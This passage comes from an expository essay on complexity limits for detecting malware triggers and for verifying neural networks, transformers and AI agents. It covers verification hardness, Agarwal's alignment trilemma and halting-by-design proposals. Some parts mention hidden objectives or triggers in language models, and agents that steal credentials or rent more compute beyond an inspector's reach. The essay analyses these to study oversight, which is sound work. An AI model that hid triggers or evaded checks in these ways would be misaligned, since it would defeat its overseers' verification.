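The last two rows differ because large numbers can be written with few digits. For example, 13 digits are enough to specify a trillion bits of memory. The argument that a perfect detector can't be much smaller than the programs it covers also leads to a proof that some problems in EXPSPACE are outside PSPACE. The EXPSPACE problem in the table is one of them, so it is provably intractable. The examples for NP, coNP and PSPACE are among the hardest problems in their classes, and they are intractable if P and NP are different.

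All these classes describe infinite families of instances, so a single circuit can't be NP-complete, just as a single program can't be undecidable. Growth rates can also be a poor guide to how hard any one instance is. A problem whose best method takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is in P, but an instance of size 2 already takes about 10³⁰ steps. Conversely, Fortnow notes in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that good tools can now solve or approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems, so he treats a proof of NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches rather than give up.

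One of these tools, MineSweeper, looks for triggers in malware. Selçuk and colleagues describe how it explores the different paths through a program. For each path, it writes a formula for the conditions that would make the program take it, and a solver looks for values that satisfy the formula. Any values it finds are a trigger, such as a particular date. In tests on real malware with triggers, MineSweeper found the trigger every time, in 2 to 28 minutes. It isn't guaranteed to succeed on other malware, whose writers may have made the conditions much harder to solve.

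### Is P different from NP?

Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. On 3 December 2026, Fortnow wrote that he didn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch gives two reasons for the belief. Many people have looked for a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem without finding one, and such an algorithm would solve every other problem in NP as well. Gasarch finds the second reason more convincing.

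A related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, was refuted in October 2026. It concerns satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for a formula's variables makes the formula true. In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of conditions that must all hold, each involving three variables. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is some fixed positive number. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, and that Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards.

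The new algorithm doesn't come close to proving that P = NP. Its running time is still far greater than any polynomial, and it doesn't improve on existing algorithms for some other NP-complete problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities, because converting them to 3-SAT adds too many variables. The refutation does remove the justification for the many hardness results that assumed the hypothesis, though those results may still be true.

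It also shows that a growth rate may reveal little about a particular instance. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search for formulas with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger formula, so the algorithm doesn't speed up any search that anyone could run, even though it overturned a major conjecture.

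Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. The refutation had lowered it from 97% to 95%, and it rose again in November after Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a version of the conjecture about computing with addition and multiplication. Even a proof that P ≠ NP might make little difference to a virus scanner because, as Computational Complexity notes, solvers could still work well on the instances people care about. P could also equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use.

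### Spinellis's mutating virus

Diomidis Spinellis applied these ideas to malware in *Reliable identification of bounded-length viruses is NP-complete* (2003). His problem is easier than Cohen's because the defender already knows the virus and the system it runs on, and only has to recognise the virus's mutated copies, which have a limited length. A scanner can search a program of N characters for a fixed signature of M characters in at most N + M steps, but a virus can avoid having a fixed signature by encrypting its body with changing keys or rewriting its own code.

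Spinellis showed that a perfect detector for such copies could solve SAT.

1. Take any formula S with N variables.
2. Write a virus in which each copy carries a flag and a counter. The first copy has the flag False and the counter 0.
3. When a copy reproduces, it uses the binary digits of its counter as values for the variables and evaluates S. If S is true for these values, the next copy's flag is True. Once the flag is True, it stays True.
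4. The next copy's counter is one higher, until the counter reaches 2ᴺ and stops.
5. Ask the detector whether the program with the flag True and the counter 2ᴺ is a descendant of the first copy. It is one exactly when some choice of values makes S true.

His example uses the formula (x₀ or x₁) and not x₀, which is true only when x₀ is false and x₁ is true. The copies behave as follows, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

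| Counter | Flag | x₀ | x₁ | Formula | Flag of next copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | False | 0 | 0 | False | False |
| 1 | False | 1 | 0 | False | False |
| 2 | False | 0 | 1 | True | True |
| 3 | True | 1 | 1 | False | True |

The fifth copy has the counter 4 and the flag True, so the formula is satisfiable. With 300 variables, the virus would need 2³⁰⁰ generations to reach its final copy, but every copy would be short, because the counter needs only 301 binary digits. A detector that always finished in polynomial time would have to predict the result without running through the generations. If P ≠ NP, no such detector can be right for every formula. The proof doesn't show that any particular virus is hard to identify. The virus in the example has only five forms, so a scanner could store them all.

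A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Spinellis proved that the problem is at least that hard but didn't discuss whether it is in NP. For the final copy with the flag True, membership in NP is easy to show, since values that satisfy S prove that the copy is a descendant. But a detector might also receive the final copy with the flag False, which is a descendant only if no values satisfy S, and in general there is no known short proof of this. Identifying all the copies of these viruses is therefore coNP-hard as well as NP-hard, and can't be in NP unless NP equals coNP.

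The label "NP-complete" fits better if a virus chooses among possible mutations at random and the number of generations is limited too. A list of the choices it made is then a short proof that one program descends from another. Without a limit on the generations, the problem can be as hard as any in PSPACE, because successive copies can act as the states of a computer with a fixed amount of memory. Selçuk and colleagues report two similar results by others. In a model by Borello and Mé, determining whether one program is a rewritten variant of another is NP-complete. Bueno and colleagues showed that detecting hidden code that a program unpacks within a limited time is also NP-complete.

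Spinellis pointed out an easy way around his theorem. A scanner could ignore the flag and the counter and report any program that contains the virus's copying code, which takes time proportional to the program's length. The scanner raises a false alarm when S can't be satisfied and someone submits a program with the flag set to True, but he expected users to tolerate that. They would have little reason to complain, because that program also copies itself and so is a virus by Cohen's definition. The scanner is wrong only about whether the program descends from the original virus.

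Spinellis was less sure that this kind of approximate detection would keep working. If viruses mutate more, the parts their copies share get shorter, and short patterns turn up in harmless files by chance. He noted that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music is likely to contain any given four-byte sequence. He asked how to define "sufficiently good detection" mathematically, much the same question Chess and White had left to theorists.

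### Rice's theorem for circuits

Spinellis's result, like Cohen's, is about one kind of question. A finite counterpart of Rice's theorem would show that a range of questions are hard. Boolean circuits are a natural place to look for one, because many different circuits can compute the same function, just as many programs can. A circuit has no loops and always finishes, so trying all 2ⁿ combinations of values for its n inputs is enough to decide any property of its function. The theorem would have to show that no method is much faster.

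A version of Rice's theorem for circuits can't hold for every non-trivial property. "Outputs 1 when every input bit is 0" depends only on the function, and some circuits have it while others don't, but running the circuit once is enough to check it. Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan therefore looked at properties that depend only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. Each such property corresponds to a set A of whole numbers, and a circuit has the property if its count is in A. If A contains only 0, the property is "never outputs 1". If A contains every whole number except 0, it is "outputs 1 on some input", and if A contains just the odd numbers, it is "outputs 1 on an odd number of inputs".

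Borchert and Stephan showed that every such property is hard unless A is empty or contains every whole number. How hard the property is depends on A. Hemaspaandra and Rothe describe and strengthen their result in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*.

- Suppose that A is finite and its largest member is a. Given a formula F, build a circuit whose count is a plus the number of solutions of F. The count is in A if F has no solutions, and too large to be in A otherwise. Deciding the property is therefore at least as hard as any problem in coNP.
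- If A is missing only finitely many numbers, let b be the largest missing one and add b instead of a. The count is now in A exactly when F has a solution, so the problem is at least as hard as any in NP.
- If A contains infinitely many numbers and is also missing infinitely many, choose a number a in A for which a + 1 is not in A. Adding a works if F has no solutions or exactly one. With two solutions the count is a + 2, which may be in A again.

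For this last kind of set, the construction proves hardness only for UP, the class of NP problems in which every "yes" instance has exactly one solution. Hemaspaandra and Rothe extended this to problems with at most some fixed number of solutions, by also counting pairs and larger groups of solutions. For example, if the set is the odd numbers and F has at most two solutions, we can build a circuit whose count is 1, plus 1 for each solution and 1 for each pair of solutions. The count is 1 if F has no solutions, 2 if it has one and 4 if it has two, so it is odd only when F has none.

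Their paper also shows a limit to such improvements. The properties in this family can all be hard for SPP, a larger class defined by counting solutions, only if SPP is much easier than theorists expect. But they did prove SPP-hardness for sets such as the odd numbers, where a fast algorithm can always find more numbers inside the set and more outside it.

These results are proved, but they imply that the properties are intractable only under unproved assumptions, and P could equal UP even if P ≠ NP. Borchert and Stephan offered stronger evidence by allowing randomness. They used Valiant and Vazirani's method of adding random conditions to a formula so that, if it has any solutions, there is a reasonable chance that exactly one remains. A fast test for any of these counting properties would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

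### Does reading the circuit help?

An inspector with black-box access can only run a circuit on chosen inputs, while one with white-box access can also read its gates. Suppose a circuit has 300 binary inputs and outputs 1 on at most one of the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. With black-box access, the inspector can do no better than try combinations, and will almost certainly never find one that makes the circuit output 1, even if it exists. This limit holds whether or not P = NP. How much white-box access helps is an open question.

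Boaz Barak and colleagues raised this question in 2001 while studying obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what it does. They proposed another finite counterpart of Rice's theorem, now known as the black-box hypothesis, for properties that depend only on a circuit's function. According to the hypothesis, if a fast algorithm can decide such a property by reading the circuit, another fast algorithm can decide it by running the circuit on chosen inputs, knowing only a limit on the circuit's size. Reading the gates might still save some time, but it would never make an infeasible problem feasible.

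Barak and colleagues also showed that someone can learn things from a program's code that they can't learn by running it. Their simplest example uses two programs that share a secret password a and a secret reply b.

1. The first program outputs b if its input is a, and 0 otherwise.
2. The second program takes another program as input, runs it on a for a limited time, and outputs 1 if the result is b.

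Someone who can only run the two programs will almost certainly never guess a, so the first one looks like a program that always outputs 0. But someone who has the first program's code can give it to the second program, which then outputs 1. No amount of scrambling the code prevents this, as long as the scrambled program still does the same thing and runs fast enough. Like Cohen's proof, this argument relies on using a program as data.

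For circuits the trick is harder, because the second circuit has a fixed number of inputs and may be too small to take a description of the first as input. Barak and colleagues got around this with encryption, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The result doesn't refute the black-box hypothesis, because it distinguishes circuits of two special kinds, while the hypothesis concerns properties that a fast algorithm can decide for every circuit.

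The hypothesis is unproved, and proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could read any circuit and determine whether it ever outputs 1, while an inspector with black-box access would still face up to 2ⁿ runs, so the hypothesis would be false. In 2017 Russell Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and colleagues showed that certain general kinds of counterexample to the hypothesis would lead to much faster ways of finding an input on which a circuit outputs 1. They conjectured that the hypothesis is false only if finding such an input is easy.

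Even if the hypothesis is true, it restricts only methods that must work on every circuit, so reading a particular circuit can still be worthwhile. For example, if a circuit simply compares its 300 inputs with a fixed string and outputs 1 when they match, an inspector can find the trigger at once by reading the gates. Computational Complexity suggested in 2025 that we can do little with neural networks beyond looking at their inputs and outputs. That is a judgement about the tools available at the time, and no theorem rules out better ones.

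## How hard is it to check a neural network on every input?

A basic neural network, like a Boolean circuit, has no loops and always finishes. Each of its layers multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to each sum. Research on verification mostly uses a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

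Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a small network that outputs the larger of its two inputs:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first term adds the difference when x₁ is larger. Bollig also shows a network with the same structure but less tidy weights, such as 0.33 and 1.13. It outputs 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, so it also seems to output roughly the larger input. But for −10 and −20 it outputs about 10.06 instead of roughly −10, an error that someone who tested only positive inputs would never find.

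### A finite table

If a network has fixed weights, stores every number in a fixed number of bits, and accepts inputs only up to a maximum length, then it has finitely many possible inputs. A checker can run the network on each one and record the outputs in a table, so any precise question about the outputs is decidable. This also works for language models, which usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random, because the table can list the probabilities that the network computes for each choice.

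A network with a 64-bit input has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. A machine that runs the network on a billion inputs per second would take about 585 years to get through them all, and a million such machines would take about five hours. But there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, which is too many to run on any amount of hardware.

The table is still too large if it covers only inputs close to a known one. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If each value can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the image has about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ versions.

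### Turning a formula into a network

A checker can analyze the weights instead of building the table. But no such method is likely to be fast for every network, because a network can represent any 3-SAT formula, with each input set to 1 for true or 0 for false.

1. For each condition "x or y or z", compute c = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z). If all three inputs are 0, then c is 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU gives 0 and c is 1.
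2. Where a condition contains "not x", use 1 − x in place of x.
3. If there are m conditions, output ReLU(Σc − (m − 1)), where Σc is the sum of the m values of c. This is 1 if every condition holds and 0 otherwise.

For example, the two conditions could be "x or y or z" and "not x or not y or z". If x and y are 1 and z is 0, the first condition gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the network outputs ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. If only x is 1, both conditions give 1 and the output is ReLU(2 − 1) = 1.

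The network outputs 1 on some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A formula with 1,000 conditions needs only 1,001 ReLUs, a small network by today's standards. A method that could quickly determine whether any given network ever outputs 1 would therefore prove that P = NP. Anyone can check a proposed input by running the network once, so the problem is also in NP, which makes it NP-complete.

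In a safety check, the question is usually the opposite one, whether a network never produces a bad output. This is among the hardest problems in coNP, as is the same question about circuits.

If the inputs can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, this encoding fails. Setting every variable to ½ makes each condition's ReLU equal to ReLU(1 − 1½) = 0, so the network outputs 1 even if the formula has no solution. The repair is to add a second output, which is the sum of the following term for every input x:

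x − ReLU(2x − 1)

This term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The question is then whether any input makes the first output 1 and the second output 0. Katz, Barrett and colleagues used gadgets of this kind in *Reluplex* (2017) to prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete.

Real-valued inputs can't be listed in a finite table, but the problem is still decidable. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving 0. Once we fix which ones are on, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can quickly determine whether any input fits that pattern and gives a bad output. A network with k ReLUs has at most 2ᵏ patterns to check. As *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains, a solver that treats every ReLU as a choice between two cases may have to check every pattern. Reluplex, a solver built by Katz and colleagues, delays each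 choice as long as possible and often avoids it.

### Low precision and transformers

Engineers often quantise a network, rounding its numbers so that each takes only a few bits. This doesn't make verification easy in general. In the encoding above, we can combine the conditions in pairs, using ReLU(c₁ + c₂ − 1), and repeat this with the results until only one is left. Every number in the network is then −2, −1, 0 or 1, so the problem is NP-complete even with two bits per number.

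Most language models are transformers, which process a sequence of tokens using a mechanism called attention. At each position, an attention layer scores the other positions and brings in information from those with high scores. Deployed models take a weighted average over many positions. In a simpler version called unique hard attention, the layer takes information only from the highest-scoring position, and a fixed rule breaks ties by picking the leftmost or rightmost one.

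Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin studied this simpler version, with inputs of any length, in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025). They proved that determining whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is determining whether two of them accept the same inputs. Both problems are therefore provably intractable, whether or not P = NP.

The proof relies on small transformers that accept only very long inputs. Consider inputs that begin like this:

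0000a#0001b#0010a#0011b#…

Suppose an input is divided by # signs into blocks, each containing a four-digit binary number. At each #, an attention layer can look back to the previous # and check that the number has gone up by one. A transformer that also requires the count to start at 0000 and end at 1111 accepts only inputs with 16 blocks. With N-digit numbers, an accepted input has 2ᴺ blocks, but the size of the transformer grows only polynomially with N.

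The block numbers can also start again after every 2ᴺ blocks, which divides the input into rows. The transformer compares each block with the one above it by looking back to the most recent block with the same number. Each row can represent a computer's memory at one moment, and the transformer can check that every row follows correctly from the one before. It accepts some input if and only if the computation it checks can finish. If that computation counts through all the values of a number with 2ᴺ binary digits, the shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2ᴺ) symbols, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ for N = 10.

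No deployed model could read such an input, because each has a context window, a maximum number of tokens. If the context window grows only polynomially with the size of the model, the problem is back in NP, since anyone can check an accepted input by running the model on it. The complexity also depends on the attention rule. If every layer attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties in favour of the leftmost, the problem is in NEXP, a class below EXPSPACE whose "yes" answers take at most exponential time to check. The counting construction breaks ties in favour of the rightmost position instead, because it has to find the most recent # sign.

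Other results concern models closer to real ones. Bergsträßer and colleagues report that Sälzer and colleagues proved in 2025 that verifying fixed-precision transformers is at least as hard as any problem in NEXP. The transformers in that proof mix averaging with hard attention and again have no fixed context window. In 2026 Sälzer and colleagues showed that verification is undecidable for averaging transformers with unlimited precision, which no deployed model has.

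### How verifiers work

These results limit methods that must be fast for every network. Actual verifiers are often fast because they don't examine every pattern of ReLUs. Suppose both inputs of Bollig's first network lie between 0 and 1, and we want to prove that its output never exceeds 1.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x₁ − x₂) lies between 0 and 1. ReLU(x₂) also lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(−x₂) is always 0. Adding these ranges gives an output between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the claim, just as the eBPF verifier's range was too wide for the program that squared a number.

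The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the first ReLU is on and the output is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁, which is at most 1. Otherwise the first ReLU is off and the output is x₂, which is also at most 1. This proves the claim for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

Leading verifiers use the same two steps, but they track linear relationships between values as well as ranges, and do thousands of calculations at once on graphics processors. They split a case only when its bounds are too loose. They also search for counterexamples directly, by gradually adjusting an input to make the output worse.

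### What they can prove

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed in July 2026. The main track had 3,373 problems, most with time limits of a few minutes or less. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. The table shows its results on eight of the 24 sets of problems.

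| Networks | Parameters | Question | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Is the advice acceptable for a whole range of flight situations? | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Encoded 3-SAT formulas | 100–35,000 | Does any input satisfy the formula? | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Do reworded sentences stay in the same class? | 418 | 662 | 0 |
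| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | Can small changes to pixels change the class? | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | Same | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Same | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly one-bit weights | 0.9–1.8 million | Same | 0 | 36 | 9 |

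Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and so up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns. When researchers first verified these networks, the problems took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems within the 116-second limit for each. Four tools solved all 100 of the encoded formulas, which had up to 100 variables and 500 conditions. Verifiers can evidently solve problems of this size despite NP-completeness.

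The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about a network with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 about vision transformers with fewer than 80,000, partly because the organisers had left out the transformer problems that a simple method could prove or an attack could refute. Difficulty also depends on how a network computes its function. A tool called Relusplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing its function, by making more of its ReLUs switch between on and off. The top two tools in the competition still solved all 120 problems built with Relusplitter.

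Training can make a network easier to verify, but it makes the network somewhat less accurate. One classifier trained this way labelled 83.54% of its test images correctly. For 66.04% of the images, the verifier α,β-CROWN also proved that changing any of the brightness values by up to two steps out of 255 would leave the label correct. A similar network trained to withstand changes of eight steps labelled only 57.19% correctly, with proofs for 35.49%. Even for networks trained like this, 2,994 out of 60,000 verification attempts were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

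Verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, but these may not all be correct. It gave ten incorrect answers on other problems, and the vision-transformer set has few if any known counterexamples that could expose a false proof. Vibecheck, which researchers wrote in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solutions and no recorded errors. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require every tool to produce a proof that other software can check.

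Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order in which the computer adds the terms. A proof about the exact network therefore may not hold for the finite table that the deployed network computes. The competition's organisers ran every proposed counterexample through the real network in a fixed software environment, but no similar test can confirm a proof that covers every input.

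Checking the two sentence classifiers comes closest to answering what people might want to know about a chatbot. One recognises users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. Before either classifier runs, a separate language model turns the sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier checks the classifier on a box around the numbers for several rewordings of one sentence, but it doesn't check the language model. A counterexample may be a point in the box that no sentence produces, and the box may miss rewordings that nobody thought of.

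Checking a large language model for hidden objectives would be much harder. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition. Most of the image problems concern tiny changes to a single picture, whereas a trigger could be anywhere among the 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts. The verifier would also need a formal definition of a bad output. Bollig notes that if we could write down exactly which pictures show a dog, we probably wouldn't need a neural network to recognise one. It is no easier to define what counts as pursuing a hidden objective.

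### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that these difficulties are permanent. The paper calls a system aligned if it scores high enough on a formally defined objective that covers every possible input. According to the paper's trilemma, no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where tractable means running in time polynomial in the network's size.

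A verifier can be any two of sound, complete and fast. One that splits cases until it has an answer is sound and complete but can be very slow. Interval bound propagation is sound and fast but fails to certify some good networks. A program that always outputs "aligned" is complete and fast but useless, because it also approves every misaligned network.

Agarwal's first theorem, on computation, combines the NP-completeness of verifying ReLU networks with Rice's theorem, which applies to systems that can simulate any Turing machine. Agarwal notes that deployed language models can't do this because they have fixed context windows and finite precision, so NP-hardness applies to them rather than undecidability. The theorem is too broad in covering "any non-trivial alignment property", since some non-trivial properties of networks are easy to check, as are some properties of circuits.

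The second theorem is about the information available to a fast verifier, which can run the network on only a limited number of inputs. Agarwal argues that an aligned and a misaligned network may agree on all of those inputs. In the paper's example, each model has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, takes a number x in the same range, and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. A model is aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means that θ is at most 0.05. The models with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values. A verifier that tries no input in that interval can't tell them apart, so it must either certify both, which is unsound, or reject both, which is incomplete.

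This argument is correct for a verifier with only black-box access. But θ is a parameter of the model, so a verifier that can read it only needs to compare it with 0.05. This check is sound, complete and fast. The paper defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the model as input, which allows it to read the parameters. But the proof assumes that two models with the same outputs on the tested inputs must get the same verdict, so the second theorem applies to testing, not to verification in general.

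The same gap undermines the claim that the two barriers are independent. Agarwal argues that the second would remain even if P = NP. But if P = NP, a sound, complete and tractable algorithm could determine from the weights of any ReLU network whether some input breaks a given linear rule, which is the problem that Katz and colleagues studied.

The second theorem assumes that, for any finite set of tests, there are two models that pass the same tests but differ in alignment. Deployed models don't satisfy this assumption either. If a model has only finitely many possible inputs, a finite set of tests can cover all of them, and two models that agree on every input can't differ in alignment. A practical version of the argument still holds, because nobody can run 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ tests.

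Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region, then applied interval bound propagation to larger and larger parts of the square. This method uses the weights to bound the output over a whole region, so it can certify infinitely many inputs in a single pass without testing any of them. It certified parts covering up to 49% of the square. From 64% upwards it was inconclusive because its ranges were too loose, though the paper presents the results as confirmation of the second theorem. An exact verifier could quickly settle the question for the whole square, because the 32 ReLUs divide the plane into at most 529 regions and the network is linear in each.

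If P ≠ NP, the first theorem alone proves the trilemma for ReLU networks, which is that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for all of them. Agarwal also sensibly recommends that anyone who claims a system is safe should specify which inputs the guarantee covers and which of the three properties it gives up. This recommendation doesn't depend on either theorem.

In *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites Agarwal as well as Bergsträßer and colleagues to argue that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment under open-ended conditions. Großmann concedes, however, that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify.

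## Do loops, memory and self-modification bring undecidability back?

A single pass of a network always finishes, but a language model usually needs many passes to produce an answer. In each pass, the model reads the text so far and computes one token, which software adds to the text before running the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a token that marks the end of its answer. Nothing in the network guarantees that this token will ever appear, so the loop could run forever, as loops in other programs can.

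Models also use the text they write as scratch paper. They can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and read them back before answering. An agent is a model in a larger loop. Its software carries out the actions the model chooses, such as editing a file, searching the web or running a program, and gives the model the results. A loop with unlimited scratch paper has everything a Turing machine has, so Rice's theorem might apply after all.

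### Transformers as Turing machines

Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2021 that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation, when they feed their output back in. According to Zhou and Lu's *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), the earliest constructions required numbers whose precision grew with the input and a model that looked back at everything it had written. Later constructions removed these requirements.

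*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of parameters, each with a fixed number of bits, can simulate any Turing machine as long as its context window can grow. The window works as a queue that holds the machine's tape.

1. Each token records one tape symbol and a state of the machine.
2. To take a step, the transformer reads the oldest token in the window and the latest state, looks up what the machine would do, and writes a new token at the end.
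3. The oldest token drops out of the window.

Moving the machine's head left can require cycling through the whole queue, so one step of the machine may take about as many tokens as the window holds. Li and Wang also proved that a transformer with a window of s tokens can solve the same problems as a Turing machine with s cells of tape, up to a constant factor in s.

Li and Wang used hard attention, but deployed models use softmax, which takes a weighted average. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for softmax, but its construction needs exponentially many steps. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) avoids this by letting the model grow with the time limit. For any limit, it constructs a softmax transformer that simulates a given Turing machine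 up to that limit, and the transformer's depth and width grow only with the logarithm of the limit. The 16-bit rounding common in practice would be accurate enough for a context of about 10³⁸ tokens.

Whether one fixed transformer is Turing-complete depends on what "fixed" includes. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer with fixed precision can't even do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, because the numbers that encode a token's position start to repeat and very small attention weights round to zero. Li and Wang get around this by adjusting the position encoding whenever the window gets longer. Qiao and colleagues instead get Turing-completeness by putting the fixed transformer in an agent with unlimited memory. Simple tools fetch the relevant part of the memory, the transformer works out one step, and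 the tools write the result back. The loop also helped in a practical test. On 1,300 arithmetic expressions, the model GLM4.5-air got 73% right in a single response and 83% as an agent that did one operation at a time.

An agent that can run code doesn't need such a construction. It could write a Python program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and delete a file if the search succeeds.

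Undecidability doesn't require a loop. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies idealised transformers that read an input once and accept or reject it. No algorithm can decide, for every such transformer, whether it accepts at least one input, even if the precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The problem becomes decidable if the input's length is limited. The undecidability therefore comes from unlimited length, whether of the input, the scratch text or the memory.

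All these proofs use weights that someone designed for the purpose. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) points out that the existence of the transformer it constructs doesn't imply that training would produce one like it.

### Finite agents in an open world

Deployed models have a fixed context window and fixed precision. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) shows that a language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite state machine, which has a limited number of states and no tape. Adding a disk makes the number of states much larger but still finite. The state-counting argument therefore applies, and every precise question about such a closed system is decidable.

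A window of a million tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, which is too many to check one by one, even before we count anything on the disk. Limiting how long the agent runs helps more. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second for three days writes about 26 million tokens, and anyone who has recorded its inputs and random choices can replay that run in about three days.

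The inspector can't replay every run that might happen. If the agent reads 1,000 web pages and each could have just two versions, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible runs, and real web pages, emails and users can vary in far more ways. The agent may also rent another computer, which would make the system larger than the one the inspector started checking.

*SoK* (2025), a review of security for AI agents, goes much further. It argues that agents with memory and tools are Turing-complete, that predicting whether one will take a sensitive action is therefore equivalent to the halting problem, and that nobody can quantify the risk in advance. But agents are Turing-complete only if their memory is unlimited. Even then, the risk from a particular agent might be quantifiable, because undecidability only rules out a method that works for all agents and all inputs. If the software enforces permissions,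 an agent without permission to send email will not send any, however unpredictable its calculations are. The review makes a better argument with its example of permission to read email. An agent may use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to steal password reset links, so a list of permissions alone doesn't show what the agent will do.

### Machines that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose to avoid undecidability by design. They assume a judge function J, a program that takes an input i and an output o and returns True if the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if J(i, o) is True for every input i, where o is the model's output for i.

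For arbitrary programs, alignment in this sense is undecidable. The proof uses a model that runs the verifier on its own code and misbehaves if the verifier approves it, as Cohen's contradictory virus does. But a network with a fixed number of layers always halts. If its input has L bits, a checker can run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply J to each result. Alignment is therefore decidable for such networks, though Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the check is intractable.

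They also suggest a less demanding method that needs no check in advance. Software runs J on each output as the network produces it and replaces any output that J rejects with a fixed one that J accepts, so the combined system is aligned by construction. Similarly, an engineer who needs a network's output to be a probability can add a final function that maps every number into the range from 0 to 1.

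An outer loop removes the guarantee, because a system that never halts may never produce a final output for J to judge. Melo and colleagues restore the guarantee with a global step counter that forces the system to stop. They conclude more generally that developers should build safety into the architecture instead of trying to establish it for an arbitrary finished model.

Melo and colleagues write that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable, but in general this holds only if there are finitely many inputs to check. A counter that halts the system after a fixed number of steps also makes the number of inputs to check finite, because a program that stops after a million steps can read at most a million symbols.

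Another of their suggestions is weaker. They would give the system a score

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

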